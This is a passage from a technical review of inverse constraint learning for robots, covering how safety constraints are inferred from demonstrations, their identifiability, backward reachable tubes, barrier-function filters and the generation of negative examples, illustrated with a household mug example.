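The multiplier λ measures how strongly a constraint pushes on the motion, and plays the same role as the weight λ that turns a constraint into a penalty. The last condition makes λ zero for any constraint whose boundary the motion doesn't touch. The dynamics add similar terms, but their multipliers can be positive or negative.

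A one-dimensional example shows how this reveals a boundary. Someone wants a mug on the counter as close as possible to a chair at the 100-centimetre mark, so the task cost is *F*(*x*) = (*x* − 100)². They put it down at 70. The gradient of the cost there is 2 × (70 − 100) = −60, so moving the mug to the right would still lower the cost by about 60 per centimetre. The known limits, such as the end of the counter and the reach of the person's arm, lie further along and don't push at all. Something unknown must supply the missing push. If it is a rule of the form *x* ≤ *b*, then *g*(*x*) = *x* − *b* and the conditions become

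$$-60+\lambda=0,\qquad \lambda\,(70-b)=0$$

The solution is λ = 60 and *b* = 70. The forbidden region starts at 70 centimetres and lies to the right, where the laptop is.

If the chair is moved to the 50-centimetre mark, the person puts the mug at 50, and the gradient and λ are both zero. The equations then hold for every *b* from 50 upwards, and also if there is no laptop, so the robot can learn only that 50 is permitted.

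A constraint can go undetected even when the motion reaches its boundary. If the chair were at exactly 70, the mug would sit at the laptop's edge, but moving it further would not improve the task, so there would be no leftover push to explain. The result also depends on which limits the model already includes. If the person's reach ended at 70, that limit would account for the whole push, and the laptop would again go undetected.

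In *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021) apply this test at every time step of a trajectory. They set the unknown constraint's push to zero and let the dynamics and known limits cancel as much of the pull toward lower cost as they can. If any pull remains, the motion is touching the unknown boundary, and the direction of the remainder shows which way the boundary faces. They discard the point if several directions fit, as can happen when a car is already braking before it reaches an obstacle.

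The KKT conditions require less of the demonstrator than the argument from better trajectories does. A person who goes round the laptop on the slightly longer side still satisfies them, as long as no small adjustment would improve the path. But less can be inferred from them. In one of the 2020 examples, an infinitely thin barrier explained two detours round a box just as well as the box did, so Chou and colleagues could not guarantee that any area was unsafe.

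### Choosing the next demonstration

Demonstrations reveal a constraint only if a motion touches it, so it matters a great deal which ones the robot gets. To choose them well, the robot needs to know where its estimate of the boundary is least certain. A Gaussian process can show this. It is a statistical model that estimates an unknown function at every point, with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the data. The 2021 method fits one to the touched points and boundary directions, without assuming that the forbidden region is made of boxes.

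The uncertainty can also serve as a safety margin, but this can mislabel many safe states as unsafe. On a simulated three-joint arm, the best guess wrongly marked 1.4% of states as safe and 0.7% as unsafe. When Chou and colleagues widened the boundary by two standard deviations, false "safe" labels fell to 0.012%, but false "unsafe" labels rose to 71%. This is a strong reason to get better data instead of adding a margin.

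Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2026), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, use the uncertainty to pick the start and goal of the next demonstration. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit the Gaussian process to the demonstrations so far, and draw several plausible constraints from it.
2. On the boundary of each plausible constraint, find the point where the model is least sure.
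3. Choose a start and a goal for which the cheapest permitted path would probably press against the true boundary near that point. Because nobody knows whether the boundary there bulges outwards or inwards, the algorithm proposes one pair for each case.
4. Obtain demonstrations between these points and add them to the data.

In the mug example, the robot might ask someone to carry coffee between two points on either side of the laptop's far edge, because every earlier demonstration passed along the near edge.

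Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. They checked what share of sampled points each method classified correctly as safe or unsafe:

| Simulated robot and constraint | Active choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, first obstacle | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Wheeled robot, second obstacle | 100% | 99.12% |
| Wheeled robot, third obstacle | 99.56% | 94.92% |
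| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 99.19% | 94.23% |

The gain in accuracy looks small because most points are easy to classify. Active choice cut the quadcopter's error rate from 5.8% to 0.8%, mostly by avoiding errors near the boundary, where accuracy matters most. In the least favourable test, a point moving in a plane around a rectangular obstacle, accuracy rose only from 96.9% to 97.6%.

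They also tested a seven-joint arm, in simulation and on real hardware with a physical obstacle. Active choice again produced fewer errors in the plotted slices of the space. They give no accuracy figure for the arm because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample, so the size of the gain is unknown for the robot most like a household one.

An optimisation program supplied the demonstrations and could carry out any request, but a person would have to refuse some. The algorithm accepted most proposed starts and goals if it estimated at least a 55% chance that they were safe, and for one kind of start it required only 30%, so in a kitchen some requests would begin with a mug already over the laptop.

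### What the method needs, and what clumsiness does to it

All these calculations need a model of the dynamics, but engineers may not have to write it by hand. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, a paper mainly about generating negative examples, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) learned the dynamics of a simulated two-legged runner from one expert trajectory. From the same trajectory, they recovered a position limit of −2.98, compared with the true value of −3.

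The reward must also be known, at least roughly. When Chou and colleagues tested uncertain rewards, 20 unknown parameters did no harm as long as every possible reward favoured short paths. With only two unknown parameters, but with possible values that let the demonstrator prefer long paths, the method could no longer guarantee anything, because a detour could reflect that preference rather than a constraint.

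The hardest requirement to meet in a home is that demonstrations be close to optimal. As with the earlier methods, a needless detour suggests a constraint that doesn't exist. The 2018 paper handles this by assuming a limit on how suboptimal the demonstrator is. If a person's cost is at most 1 + δ times the best possible, then only trajectories with a cost below the demonstrated cost divided by 1 + δ must be unsafe. If someone at most 10% slower than necessary takes a six-second detour, every route under about 5.5 seconds must still be unsafe, including the four-second one over the laptop. If the person may be 60% slower, the cut-off drops to 3.75 seconds, and the detour is no longer evidence that the route over the laptop is unsafe.

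Nobody knows δ for a real person, so researchers have to guess it. When people steered a simulated car around an obstacle, Chou and colleagues treated routes below 90% of the demonstrated cost as certainly unsafe and gave those between 90% and 100% a lower probability of being unsafe. The error was the highest in any of their experiments. The 2019 paper used the same 90% cut-off for five demonstrations in which a person moved the cup-carrying arm in virtual reality. Chou and colleagues also had to let the solver ignore lower-cost trajectories that were inconsistent with the rest. The learned constraint at first forbade too many tilt angles, but the fifth demonstration used an extreme tilt, which removed much of the error.

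Clumsiness instead creates a leftover pull in the KKT conditions where there is no boundary. Someone who puts the mug down at 70 centimetres because they don't bother to reach further leaves the same pull of 60 as someone avoiding a laptop. With imperfect demonstrations the forces never balance exactly, so the 2020 method looks for the constraint that makes the total imbalance smallest. The guarantee then no longer holds, because no general formula relates how clumsy a motion is to how badly it violates the conditions.

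The method can still produce a usable answer. In a test with a robot bartender, Chou and colleagues used five human demonstrations in virtual reality to fit 15 numbers covering the furniture, the tilt of the glass and the space around the customer. This took 17 seconds on a laptop. They report that the regions learned from imperfect demonstrations still tended to lie inside the true ones.

That doesn't always happen. Zhang and colleagues also tried to recover a position limit of −3 for the simulated ant, whose demonstration fitted the KKT conditions less well than the runner's. They got −2.05, a limit that would keep the ant out of a strip of safe ground almost one unit wide.

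## Why demonstrations do not settle which constraint was obeyed

Different constraints can produce exactly the same behaviour, so even perfect demonstrations would leave some uncertainty about which one was obeyed. Better demonstrators would remove many of the errors caused by clumsiness, but not this uncertainty. A constraint is *identifiable* if the data could single it out. Usually they can't, which is why Liu and colleagues call the inference problem ill-posed.

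### Many forbidden regions fit the same path

Liu and colleagues draw a demonstrator's path across a grid and three different forbidden regions that all explain it. A barrier in the central row matters most because it accounts for the path's extra steps. Bans in the top and bottom rows barely affect the demonstrator's path, so it provides almost no evidence for or against them.

The usual tie-breaker is to prefer the smallest forbidden set. In the survey's version, the algorithm looks for the set *C* that maximises

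$$\log P(\text{runs that } C \text{ rules out})-\alpha\,|C|$$

where |*C*| is the number of forbidden state-action pairs, α sets the price of each one, and *C* may not rule out any demonstration.

But real hazards are not always small. A thin strip of forbidden space along the laptop's front edge explains the detour as well as a ban on the whole laptop does, and it contains fewer cells. The strip keeps the robot away from the laptop as long as the robot starts from the kitchen counter. If someone leaves a mug on the shelf behind the laptop, the robot can carry it over the keyboard without crossing the strip. A phone lying behind the laptop is also at risk. Once the laptop is forbidden, no quick route from the counter passes over the phone, so adding the phone to *C* adds a penalty of α per cell without explaining the detour any better.

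Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out which cost functions count as valid explanations of an expert's behaviour. They consider each action in each state and ask what would happen if the robot took that action and then carried on as the expert does:

| Does the expert take the action? | Total reward, compared with the expert's | Total cost, compared with the expert's |
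|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | The same |
| No | Higher | Must be higher |
| No | The same or lower | No higher |

Only the middle row is evidence of a ban. The behaviour in the last row would be equally plausible with or without a ban, but the definition adds no penalty for such actions, so it builds in a preference for fewer bans.

### Hazards that no rewarding route passes

Most of a house falls into that last row. For example, a person who dries dishes at the sink and hangs the tea towel beside it never goes near the hob across the kitchen, so a thousand recordings of this chore contain no evidence for a rule against holding towels near a lit hob. The robot may need that rule the first time someone asks it to fetch a pan while it holds the towel.

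When demonstrations give no evidence about a place, the robot's rule there depends on the algorithm's default. Scobee and Sastry's greedy method leaves such places permitted. Methods that train a classifier to separate demonstrated states from others can forbid them. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) had a simulated robot drive past a circular obstacle. The demonstrations clustered around the obstacle, and the learned constraint marked both the obstacle and the empty space far from it as unsafe. In the kitchen example, the first default would fail to ban the towel from the hob, and the second might ban it from the spare bedroom.

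More recordings of the same chore don't help with either error. The robot needs to see a task that gives someone a reason to pass the hob. Demonstrations of several tasks may happen to include one, or the robot could request one using the method of Qiu and colleagues. Someone still has to perform each task, and a home has far more combinations of objects and places than anyone will demonstrate.

### A constraint or a penalty

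Demonstrations also do not show how strongly a person objects to what they avoid. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the shorter of two routes passes through a certain state and earns a reward of 10, while the longer one avoids that state and earns 9. The expert always takes the longer route.

The expert may take the longer route because a constraint forbids entering the state on the shorter one, or because entering that state carries a penalty of slightly more than 1. With a penalty of 1.1, for instance, the shorter route is worth 8.9 and the longer one 9, so a robot that maximises reward takes the longer route, as the expert does.

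Now suppose the longer route becomes a little worse and earns only 8.8, perhaps because someone has left a chair in the way:

| Setting | Shorter route after penalty | Longer route | Robot with the penalty | Robot with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9 | 9.0 | Longer route | Longer route |
| Chair in the way | 8.9 | 8.8 | Shorter route | Longer route |

If the expert always picks the better route, the demonstrations establish only that the penalty is more than 1. A penalty of 1.1 and one of 1,000 fit the demonstrations equally well, and so does a constraint, which acts like an infinite penalty. But a penalty of 1.1 would no longer keep the expert off the penalized route if that route's advantage grew by only 0.2.

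An expert who takes a longer route might only mildly dislike the shorter one, and would use it if the longer one were blocked. A robot that had learned this preference as a constraint would instead make a very long detour or give up. Such excess caution is the better mistake for a hazard like hot coffee near a child, but in a home with hundreds of learned rules it could make the robot useless.

### The case for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning

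Some researchers doubt that learning an explicit constraint is worth the effort. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth argued in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that it is often enough to use inverse reinforcement learning, the older and simpler problem of inferring a reward from behaviour.

Inverse constraint learning normally has three nested levels. The outermost searches for a cost function *c*, the next for the weight λ that makes the robot respect it, and the innermost for the policy π that does best given both. Hugessen and colleagues prove that the middle level is often redundant:

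$$\max_{c}\,\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\min_{\pi}\big[J(\pi_E,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,r-\lambda c)\big]=\max_{c}\,\min_{\pi}\big[J(\pi_E,r-c)-J(\pi,r-c)\big]$$

As before, *J* is an expected total and *E* marks the expert. The equation holds if the candidate cost functions form a *convex cone*, which here means that multiplying any candidate by a non-negative number gives another candidate. The left side is at least as large as the right because λ = 1 is one of the options, and the right side is at least as large as the left because λ*c* is itself a candidate. The result applies to a network whose output can grow without limit, but not to one whose output must lie between 0 and 1, such as the one Anwar and colleagues use.

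They tested the idea on the five simulated robots from the benchmark by Liu, Luo and colleagues, training each for 5 million steps with five random seeds. A basic version broke the constraint less often than Anwar and colleagues' method, and the difference was statistically significant on three of four summary statistics. A version with three practical improvements also earned significantly more reward before its first violation on all four statistics. They had to tune only one setting for each robot, a learning rate.

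Hugessen and colleagues don't conclude that their method is better in general, because the two methods they compared used different underlying reinforcement learning algorithms. Their results also varied a lot between seeds. More importantly for a household robot, every test took place in the setting where the robot had learned the cost.

Yue and colleagues replied by analyzing what happens when the learned correction or constraint is transferred to a new setting. They agree that learning a correction to the reward takes less data. Their upper bound on the number of samples is smaller by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, ignoring other constants. With γ at 0.99, that factor is 10,000. Learning an explicit constraint takes more data because the algorithm must also work out which untried actions would have earned more than the expert's. But they prove that a change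 in rewards or dynamics can cancel a reward correction, as the chair did in the route example. A transferred cost function keeps the robot safe in the critical regions that the old and new settings share.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Hugessen and colleagues' claim that nothing is lost in transfer is about transferring the learned function as a constraint, with a new λ computed for the new task. The criticism applies to a robot that keeps the old correction as part of its reward. A designer can therefore learn the function with the simpler method and still enforce it as a constraint.

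The simpler method determines the cost only up to an unknown scale. The scale does not affect a hard constraint with a threshold of zero, but a neural network rarely outputs exactly zero, so someone has to choose a cut-off. A soft constraint is harder to recover because, if the units of cost are arbitrary, a threshold of 0.05 no longer means that the mug may cross the laptop in one run out of twenty.

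### When the reward is uncertain as well

All of this assumes that the reward is known. In a home, someone would probably have to estimate it from the behaviour of people who were already following their own safety rules. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the reverse problem, in which the constraints are known and the reward must be inferred from behaviour.

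In the simplest example, a person repeatedly chooses between two actions worth 0 and 2, with some randomness. With no constraint, they would pick the better action 88% of the time. A safety constraint lets them pick it at most 75% of the time, so they pick it 75% of the time. An observer who doesn't know about this cap would infer a difference in value of only ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. If the observer knows about the cap, they can infer only that the difference is at least 1.1, because any larger difference would also lead the person to pick the better action 75% of the time.

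Their general theorem describes every reward that would make the observed behaviour optimal. Starting from one such reward, anyone can make the following changes without affecting the behaviour:

- Add a credit for being in a state and a matching charge for moving on to it from the previous one. These cancel over a run in a way that doesn't favour any policy.
- Add any non-negative multiple of the cost of a safety constraint that the person has pushed to its limit.
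- Lower the reward of an action that the person never takes. Under the usual maximum-entropy model this doesn't arise, because people take every action occasionally.

The change involving safety costs creates a problem for constraint learning. Chou and colleagues can detect a constraint only where a motion presses against it, and this theorem implies that the reward is harder to identify in those cases. How hard the motion presses depends on how much the person wanted to go further, which their behaviour at the boundary doesn't reveal.

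Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a learned reward gives the right behaviour under all nearby dynamics and all constraint limits only if it matches the true reward up to an added constant. One expert's behaviour cannot identify the reward that precisely if the reward could be any function. It can if the designer restricts the reward to a few features that cannot reproduce the credits and safety costs in the list. Checking that condition requires knowing the dynamics and the constraints.

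They tested this on a grid of 36 cells with two constrained areas. Two versions of the learner took the constraints into account, and two ignored them and let the reward absorb their effect. The table shows how far each learner fell short of the expert, first under the original constraints and then with the constraints lifted:

| Learner | Where reward was possible | Loss under original constraints | Loss with constraints lifted |
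|---|---|---|---|
| Models the constraints | 20 edge cells | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 |
| Models the constraints | All 36 cells | Nearly 0 | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the constraints | 20 edge cells | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the constraints | All 36 cells | 0.010 | 0.59 |

The learner in the last row looked quite good in the original setting but was the worst of the four once the rules no longer applied. A household robot that had learned avoiding the laptop as part of its reward would have the same problem, and might keep avoiding the empty table after someone packed the laptop away.

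This is a small grid, and the learners had access to the expert's exact behaviour, which no real robot would have. Still, it seems sound to estimate the reward from behaviour that the unknown constraint doesn't affect. Scobee and Sastry did this by recording people crossing the floor before adding the obstacle. There are fewer chances to do so in homes, because nobody will remove every hazard just to record behaviour without them.

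### The mug that can no longer stop

Even if demonstrations covered every safe state, the reward were known and the algorithm were perfect, the robot would not learn exactly which states are harmful.

Control engineers distinguish between two sets of states. The *failure set* contains the states in which harm has already happened, such as the mug having hit the laptop. The *backward reachable tube* contains the states from which no action by the robot is guaranteed to avoid the failure set. Suppose a robot hand moves towards the laptop at one metre per second and can slow down by five metres per second each second, so it needs 10 centimetres to stop. If it is 8 centimetres away at that speed, it hasn't hit the laptop yet but will, so that state is in the tube and outside the failure set.

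Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that inverse constraint learning finds the tube. They begin with a lemma about two experts who want the same thing. One avoids only the failure set, and the other avoids the whole tube. The lemma states that both experts have the same set of best policies:

1. An expert who never enters the failure set never enters the tube either, because entering the tube would lead to failure later.
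2. An expert who never enters the tube never enters the failure set, because the failure set is part of the tube.

So the demonstrations cannot show which of the two sets the expert had in mind. The argument requires a hard constraint and assumes that disturbances such as wind or friction are always as harmful as possible. In a calm kitchen, a person's demonstration could pass safely through a state where a badly timed nudge would have caused a spill, even though that state is in the tube by definition.

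The main theorem shows that one round of an ideal algorithm finds the tube exactly. The learner starts with no constraint and maximises reward with some randomness, so it visits every state at least occasionally. The expert also behaves somewhat randomly, and visits every state outside the tube and none inside it. The algorithm then trains the best possible classifier to tell the learner's states from the expert's. For a state *s*, this classifier outputs

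$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

where ρ measures how often each of them visits the state. Inside the tube, the expert's number is zero and the learner's is not, so the result is infinite. Everywhere else it is finite. The states with infinite cost are therefore exactly the tube.

The least realistic assumption is that the expert visits every safe state. Qadri and colleagues relax it by pooling demonstrations from many tasks, so that the demonstrations only have to cover the safe states together. The theorem also assumes an unrestricted cost function and exact optimisation.

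### A nimble car and a sluggish one

They tested the result with a simulated car whose state consisted of its position and heading. The car had to drive from various starting points to various goals without hitting a circular obstacle of radius 1. An agile version could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units, and a sluggish version by up to 0.7. Random pushes disturbed both.

For each version, Qadri and colleagues trained experts that knew where the obstacle was and collected about 200 demonstrations. They ran the multi-task algorithm of Kim, Swamy and colleagues on these demonstrations. Separately, they used the equations of motion to compute the true tubes on a grid of 8 million points.

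The sluggish car had the larger tube, and the learned constraint resembled the computed tube for both cars. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations, since the resources needed for training had limited them to about 200 tasks. The experiment supports the theorem, but it used only one simple system and three random seeds, so it doesn't show how well the approximation holds for a robot arm.

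The agile car could dodge the obstacle almost instantly, so its tube was nearly the same as the obstacle. Earlier studies often used agile simulated robots, for which a learned tube looks just like the failure set. This helps explain why researchers could overlook the difference between the two.

### Moving the rule to a robot with different brakes

A tube depends on the demonstrator's dynamics, so a rule learned from one robot may not suit another. For example, the robot hand needs 10 centimetres to stop from one metre per second, but a heavier hand might need 20.

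If the light robot uses the heavy robot's rule, it stays 20 centimetres away at that speed, although 10 would be enough. This is safe but overcautious, and in a narrow kitchen it might leave no permitted route.

Applying the light robot's rule to the heavy robot works better. The rule forbids fewer states, and the heavy robot can follow it as long as its planner accounts for how slowly it brakes. However, a simple filter that checks only one step ahead would let the heavy robot come within 15 centimetres at full speed, too late to stop.

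Qadri and colleagues claim that moving a rule from a moderately agile robot to a sluggish one also makes the sluggish robot overcautious. This doesn't seem to follow from their assumptions, which place the moderate robot's tube inside the sluggish one's. If the sluggish robot starts outside its own tube, it can stay outside it for good, so it never has to enter the smaller one. The borrowed rule therefore rules out nothing that was safe for the sluggish robot. In the example, the heavy robot already has to keep 20 centimetres away, so a rule requiring 10 adds nothing.

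Reach also matters, because if two arms turn and brake their joints equally fast, the hand of the arm with twice the reach travels twice as far before it stops. Their analysis also assumes that both robots describe their state in the same way, so it doesn't cover transferring a rule about joint angles to an arm with different joints. A person's demonstrations also depend on that person's own dynamics. Someone who can steady a tilting mug with a flick of the wrist may safely carry it through states from which a robot would spill it.

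Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the failure set itself by collecting demonstrations under several different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. This keeps the failure set, which belongs to every robot's tube, and removes any state from which at least one robot can avoid failure.

Intersecting the tubes learned from different robots is left for future work, and it has two likely problems. First, if the tubes are nested, the intersection is the smallest tube, so the sluggish robots contribute nothing. The method helps more if the robots have different strengths, for example if one brakes well and another steers well. Second, missed hazards accumulate, because the combined constraint permits a dangerous state if any one of the learned constraints does. If each of five constraints independently misses 2% of the truly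 dangerous states, the intersection misses almost 10%.

### Turning the inferred constraint into a safety filter

A tube is hard to transfer to another robot, but it is what a safety filter needs on the original one. A filter given only the failure set would have to compute when to start braking.

Yang and Sibai use inferred constraints to train a *control barrier function*, a function *B* that is positive in safe states and reaches zero at the boundary. At each moment, the filter picks the action *u* closest to the one the task controller wants, subject to

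$$\dot B(x,u)+\alpha\,B(x)\ge 0$$

where *x* is the state, the dot means rate of change, and α is a positive constant. The robot may approach the boundary, but only at a speed that shrinks as it gets closer. Suppose *B* is the distance from the laptop, α is 2 per second, and the hand can change speed instantly. At 30 centimetres the hand may approach at up to 60 centimetres per second, and at 5 centimetres only at 10. For a hand that needs room to brake, plain distance won't do as a barrier function, because the filter might demand a stop that the motors can't deliver.

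The training procedure needs expert demonstrations, the dynamics, and a controller that does the task while ignoring safety. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the task controller in simulation, and use the current inferred constraint to label each state safe or unsafe.
2. Train a neural network on these labels to serve as the barrier function.
3. Run the task controller again with the barrier function filtering its actions.
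4. Retrain the constraint to tell these filtered runs from the expert's, and go back to step 1.

Yang and Sibai also used a shortcut that searches a grid of possible actions during training and fits the barrier function only at the end. They tested the method on four simulated systems and compared it with a barrier function trained on the true labels, and with ROCBF, an earlier method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, with the percentage that reached the goal in brackets:

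| System | Inferred labels | True labels | ROCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0.0 (80.6) | 0.0 (86.2) | 0.0 (9.8) |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 (99.8) | 0.6 (99.4) | 5.0 (95.0) |
| Car with fixed speed | 1.8 (97.6) | 0.3 (99.6) | 69.3 (6.4) |
| Quadcopter | 17.1 (77.2) | 1.5 (98.0) | 75.0 (0.0) |

The inferred labels worked nearly as well as the true ones on the pendulum and the car, but the quadcopter crashed more than ten times as often with inferred labels. Yang and Sibai describe the overall performance as comparable to training with true labels, which is too generous for the quadcopter. The shortcut caused some of the extra crashes. Without it, training took about 25% longer and collisions fell to 9.3%, still six times the rate with true labels.

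The results also depend on the threshold above which the inferred constraint counts a state as unsafe. Yang and Sibai used values from 0.3 to 0.6 for the different systems, and a poor choice made performance much worse. They suggest trying several values and keeping the one that does best on validation data. That is easy in a simulator that detects every collision, but in a home somebody would first have to recognise which runs had ended in harm. This may be difficult, since the method is meant for cases where the failure set is hard to specify.

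## Making negative examples without unsafe behaviour

A *negative example* is a state, action or whole run labelled unsafe. Demonstrations contain none, because researchers assume that every demonstration is safe. Collecting negative examples on a real robot would mean letting it cause damage, such as by pouring coffee into a laptop. Researchers instead work out which undemonstrated motions must have been unsafe, or simulate accidents.

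### What a network learns from safe runs alone

Suppose an engineer trains a network to classify states as safe or unsafe, but has only states from safe demonstrations. The network can get every training example right by labelling all states safe, including those above the laptop. It can do equally well by labelling only the demonstrated states safe.

Zhang and colleagues trained constraint networks in this way for five simulated robots. On average, the networks gave an unsafe state a higher danger score than a safe one 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

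The simplest way to make negative examples is to label every unvisited state unsafe, but most of those labels will be wrong. If a worktop has 100 cells, the laptop covers 6 of them and demonstrations pass through 30 others, this rule labels 70 cells unsafe, including 64 that are safe.

Anwar and colleagues consider only places where a reward-seeking policy would go, which helps. But most of the quickest path to the table is harmless, and only the stretch above the laptop should count as a negative example.

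### Keeping only the most reliable negatives

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, treat this as a problem of missing labels. Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier from one set of examples known to be positive and another set that mixes positives and negatives. Here "positive" means safe. The demonstrations are the positive set, and a policy's own simulated runs are the mixed one. Each round has four steps:

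1. Train a policy under the current constraint, and run it from the same starting points as the demonstrations.
2. Keep the runs that earn more than the matching demonstration, after an allowance for how far the demonstrator may fall short of the best. These runs probably break the constraint somewhere.
3. For each state in them, measure the average distance to the nearest few demonstrated states. Label the state unsafe if this distance exceeds a threshold. Then add the state from each run that lies closest to the ones already labelled, which moves the boundary nearer to the demonstrations.
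4. Train a classifier on the demonstrations and on the unsafe labels from this round and all earlier ones.

With a threshold of 10 centimetres, a mug position 2 centimetres off the demonstrated path stays unlabelled, while one over the middle of the laptop, 25 centimetres from the nearest demonstration, becomes a negative example. An earlier version of the method, *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024), trained a classifier to separate demonstrated from unlabelled states and then moved the classifier's cut-off. The newer version no longer has to assume that the policy and the demonstrator visit safe states in similar proportions.

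The threshold largely determines how many states the robot treats as unsafe. At zero, nearly every state that the policy visits but the demonstrations don't is labelled unsafe, and the original problem returns. Peng and Billard concede that the threshold can be tricky to choose. For a simulated runner whose state has 18 numbers, they set it by guessing that about 80% of the states an unconstrained policy visited were unsafe.

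In a simulated task where a robot's hand had to avoid tall cylinders, a constraint learned from ten demonstrations covered 94% of the unsafe space. Only 48% of the space it forbade was unsafe, so it forbade about twice as much as it should have. With a different kind of controller, the figures were 99.9% and 42%. The resulting policies broke the true constraint in fewer than 0.5% of steps, probably in part because the learned constraint also forbade so much safe space.

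The method did better on a speed limit, which it learned from 30 demonstrations. The researchers measured how well the learned unsafe set matched the true one by dividing the volume of their intersection by the volume of their union, so a perfect match scores 1. The method scored 0.87, compared with 0.77 for Anwar and colleagues' method, and its policy broke the limit in 3.5% of steps, compared with 28% for theirs.

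### Imagining runs that would have earned more

Peng and Billard's policy has to train by acting in simulation, where it breaks the constraint. *Offline* methods learn from fixed recordings instead, but ICSDICE, the main earlier one, needs a second set of recordings from policies that may have broken the constraint. To collect these for a household robot, someone would first have to let it cause spills.

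Zhang and colleagues removed this requirement with a method called Counterfactual KKT, or CF-KKT. It generates *counterfactual trajectories*, which are runs that the demonstrator could have taken but did not. The method has five steps:

1. Fit a neural network to the safe demonstrations that predicts the next state from the current state and action. This is the learned dynamics. Fit a second network, *V*, that estimates how much reward the expert still collects from a given state onwards.
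2. Take a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration and make 64 copies of its actions, each with random changes.
3. Use the learned dynamics to predict where each altered sequence leads. Do the same for the expert's own actions, so that errors in the model affect both sides of the comparison.
4. Keep an altered run if it earns more than the expert's.
5. Train the constraint network to score the kept runs as unsafe, while also requiring it to permit the demonstrations and roughly satisfy the KKT conditions for a best permitted motion.

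The comparison in step 4 adds up the discounted rewards *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on over a stretch of *H* steps, and then adds the value of the final state *s*:

$$J=r_0+\gamma r_1+\dots+\gamma^{H-1}r_{H-1}+\gamma^{H}V(s)$$

The method keeps an altered run if its *J* is higher than the expert's. The last term, *V*, matters because a run can gain reward quickly and still end in a bad position. In the mug task, every two-second stretch loses two points, so any difference in *J* comes from *V*. An imagined run that cuts the corner of the laptop and ends one second nearer the table has a *J* about one point higher than the expert's.

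If the demonstration was the best safe run, any run with a higher reward must break the constraint in at least one step. This lemma justifies labelling such runs unsafe. Chou and colleagues make the same argument about lower-cost trajectories.

The lemma also assumes exact dynamics and an exact *V*, and it makes a stronger assumption about the demonstrator than the KKT conditions do. If a demonstrator pauses to look at the clock, an imagined run without the pause scores higher and becomes a negative example, even though it is safe. Peng and Billard's allowance for imperfect demonstrators can reduce such errors, but CF-KKT keeps any higher-scoring run as a negative example.

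Even under these assumptions, the lemma guarantees only one unsafe step, while the training raises the average danger score over all 24 steps. Zhang and colleagues checked the kept runs against the true constraints and found that at least 92% of runs on every robot contained a violation. Between 75% and 100% of the individual states were unsafe, depending on the robot, so on the worst robot about a quarter of the states in the kept runs were safe.

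### How well the imagined labels work

Zhang and colleagues first tested CF-KKT in four simulated mazes. Its average overlap with the true unsafe region was 0.707. ICSDICE scored 0.425, and SMODICE, an imitation method they adapted to mark unsafe states, scored 0.379. Both also received 7,000 steps of data that could include violations.

For every method, the researchers marked the 15% of positions with the highest danger scores as unsafe. This fixed the size of the unsafe region, so the evaluation scores mostly measure whether a method finds the region's correct shape and location.

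The next test used five simulated walking robots. CF-KKT learned each constraint from 50,000 steps of safe data, and ICSDICE had 200,000 further steps from less careful policies. The table shows how many steps out of 1,000 broke the true constraint when a policy used each learned constraint:

| Robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 96.8% |
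| Ant, joint speed | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81.4% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84.1% |
| Runner, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 34.6% |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56.3% |

These are large improvements, but a robot that breaks its constraint in 74 steps out of 1,000 is still unsafe. CF-KKT earned more reward than ICSDICE on two robots and less on the other three. It learned the constraints without unsafe data, but the policies in the table were trained with some. To match earlier studies, the researchers trained them partly on the less careful runs, after filtering out the steps that the constraint marked unsafe.

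A network trained only on imagined negatives was still too cautious and rejected every state in the test data. With the demonstrations added as safe examples, it accepted at most 15% of the test data for any robot, although between 26% and 77% was safe. The full method, with the optimality conditions, came much closer but was still too cautious for all five robots.

The method requires the true reward and its slope, meaning how the reward changes with small changes in state or action. When the researchers replaced the true reward with a network trained only to match its values, violations increased on all five robots. Training the network to match the true slopes as well reversed much of that increase, but anyone who has the true slopes already knows nearly everything about the reward.

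Errors in the learned dynamics are harder to detect. The random changes pushed more than half of the walking robots' motor commands to the end of their range, so the model had to predict the effects of many commands that the expert never gave. Its labels were still mostly right in these simulations, but liquid in a mug may behave quite differently at speeds that no careful person used.

### Pushing the demonstrator towards danger

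Like other methods that rely on reward, CF-KKT misses hazards such as the tea towel over the lit hob, where breaking the rule would bring no extra reward. If engineers already know what the failure looks like, they can instead steer the demonstrator towards it and record the recovery.

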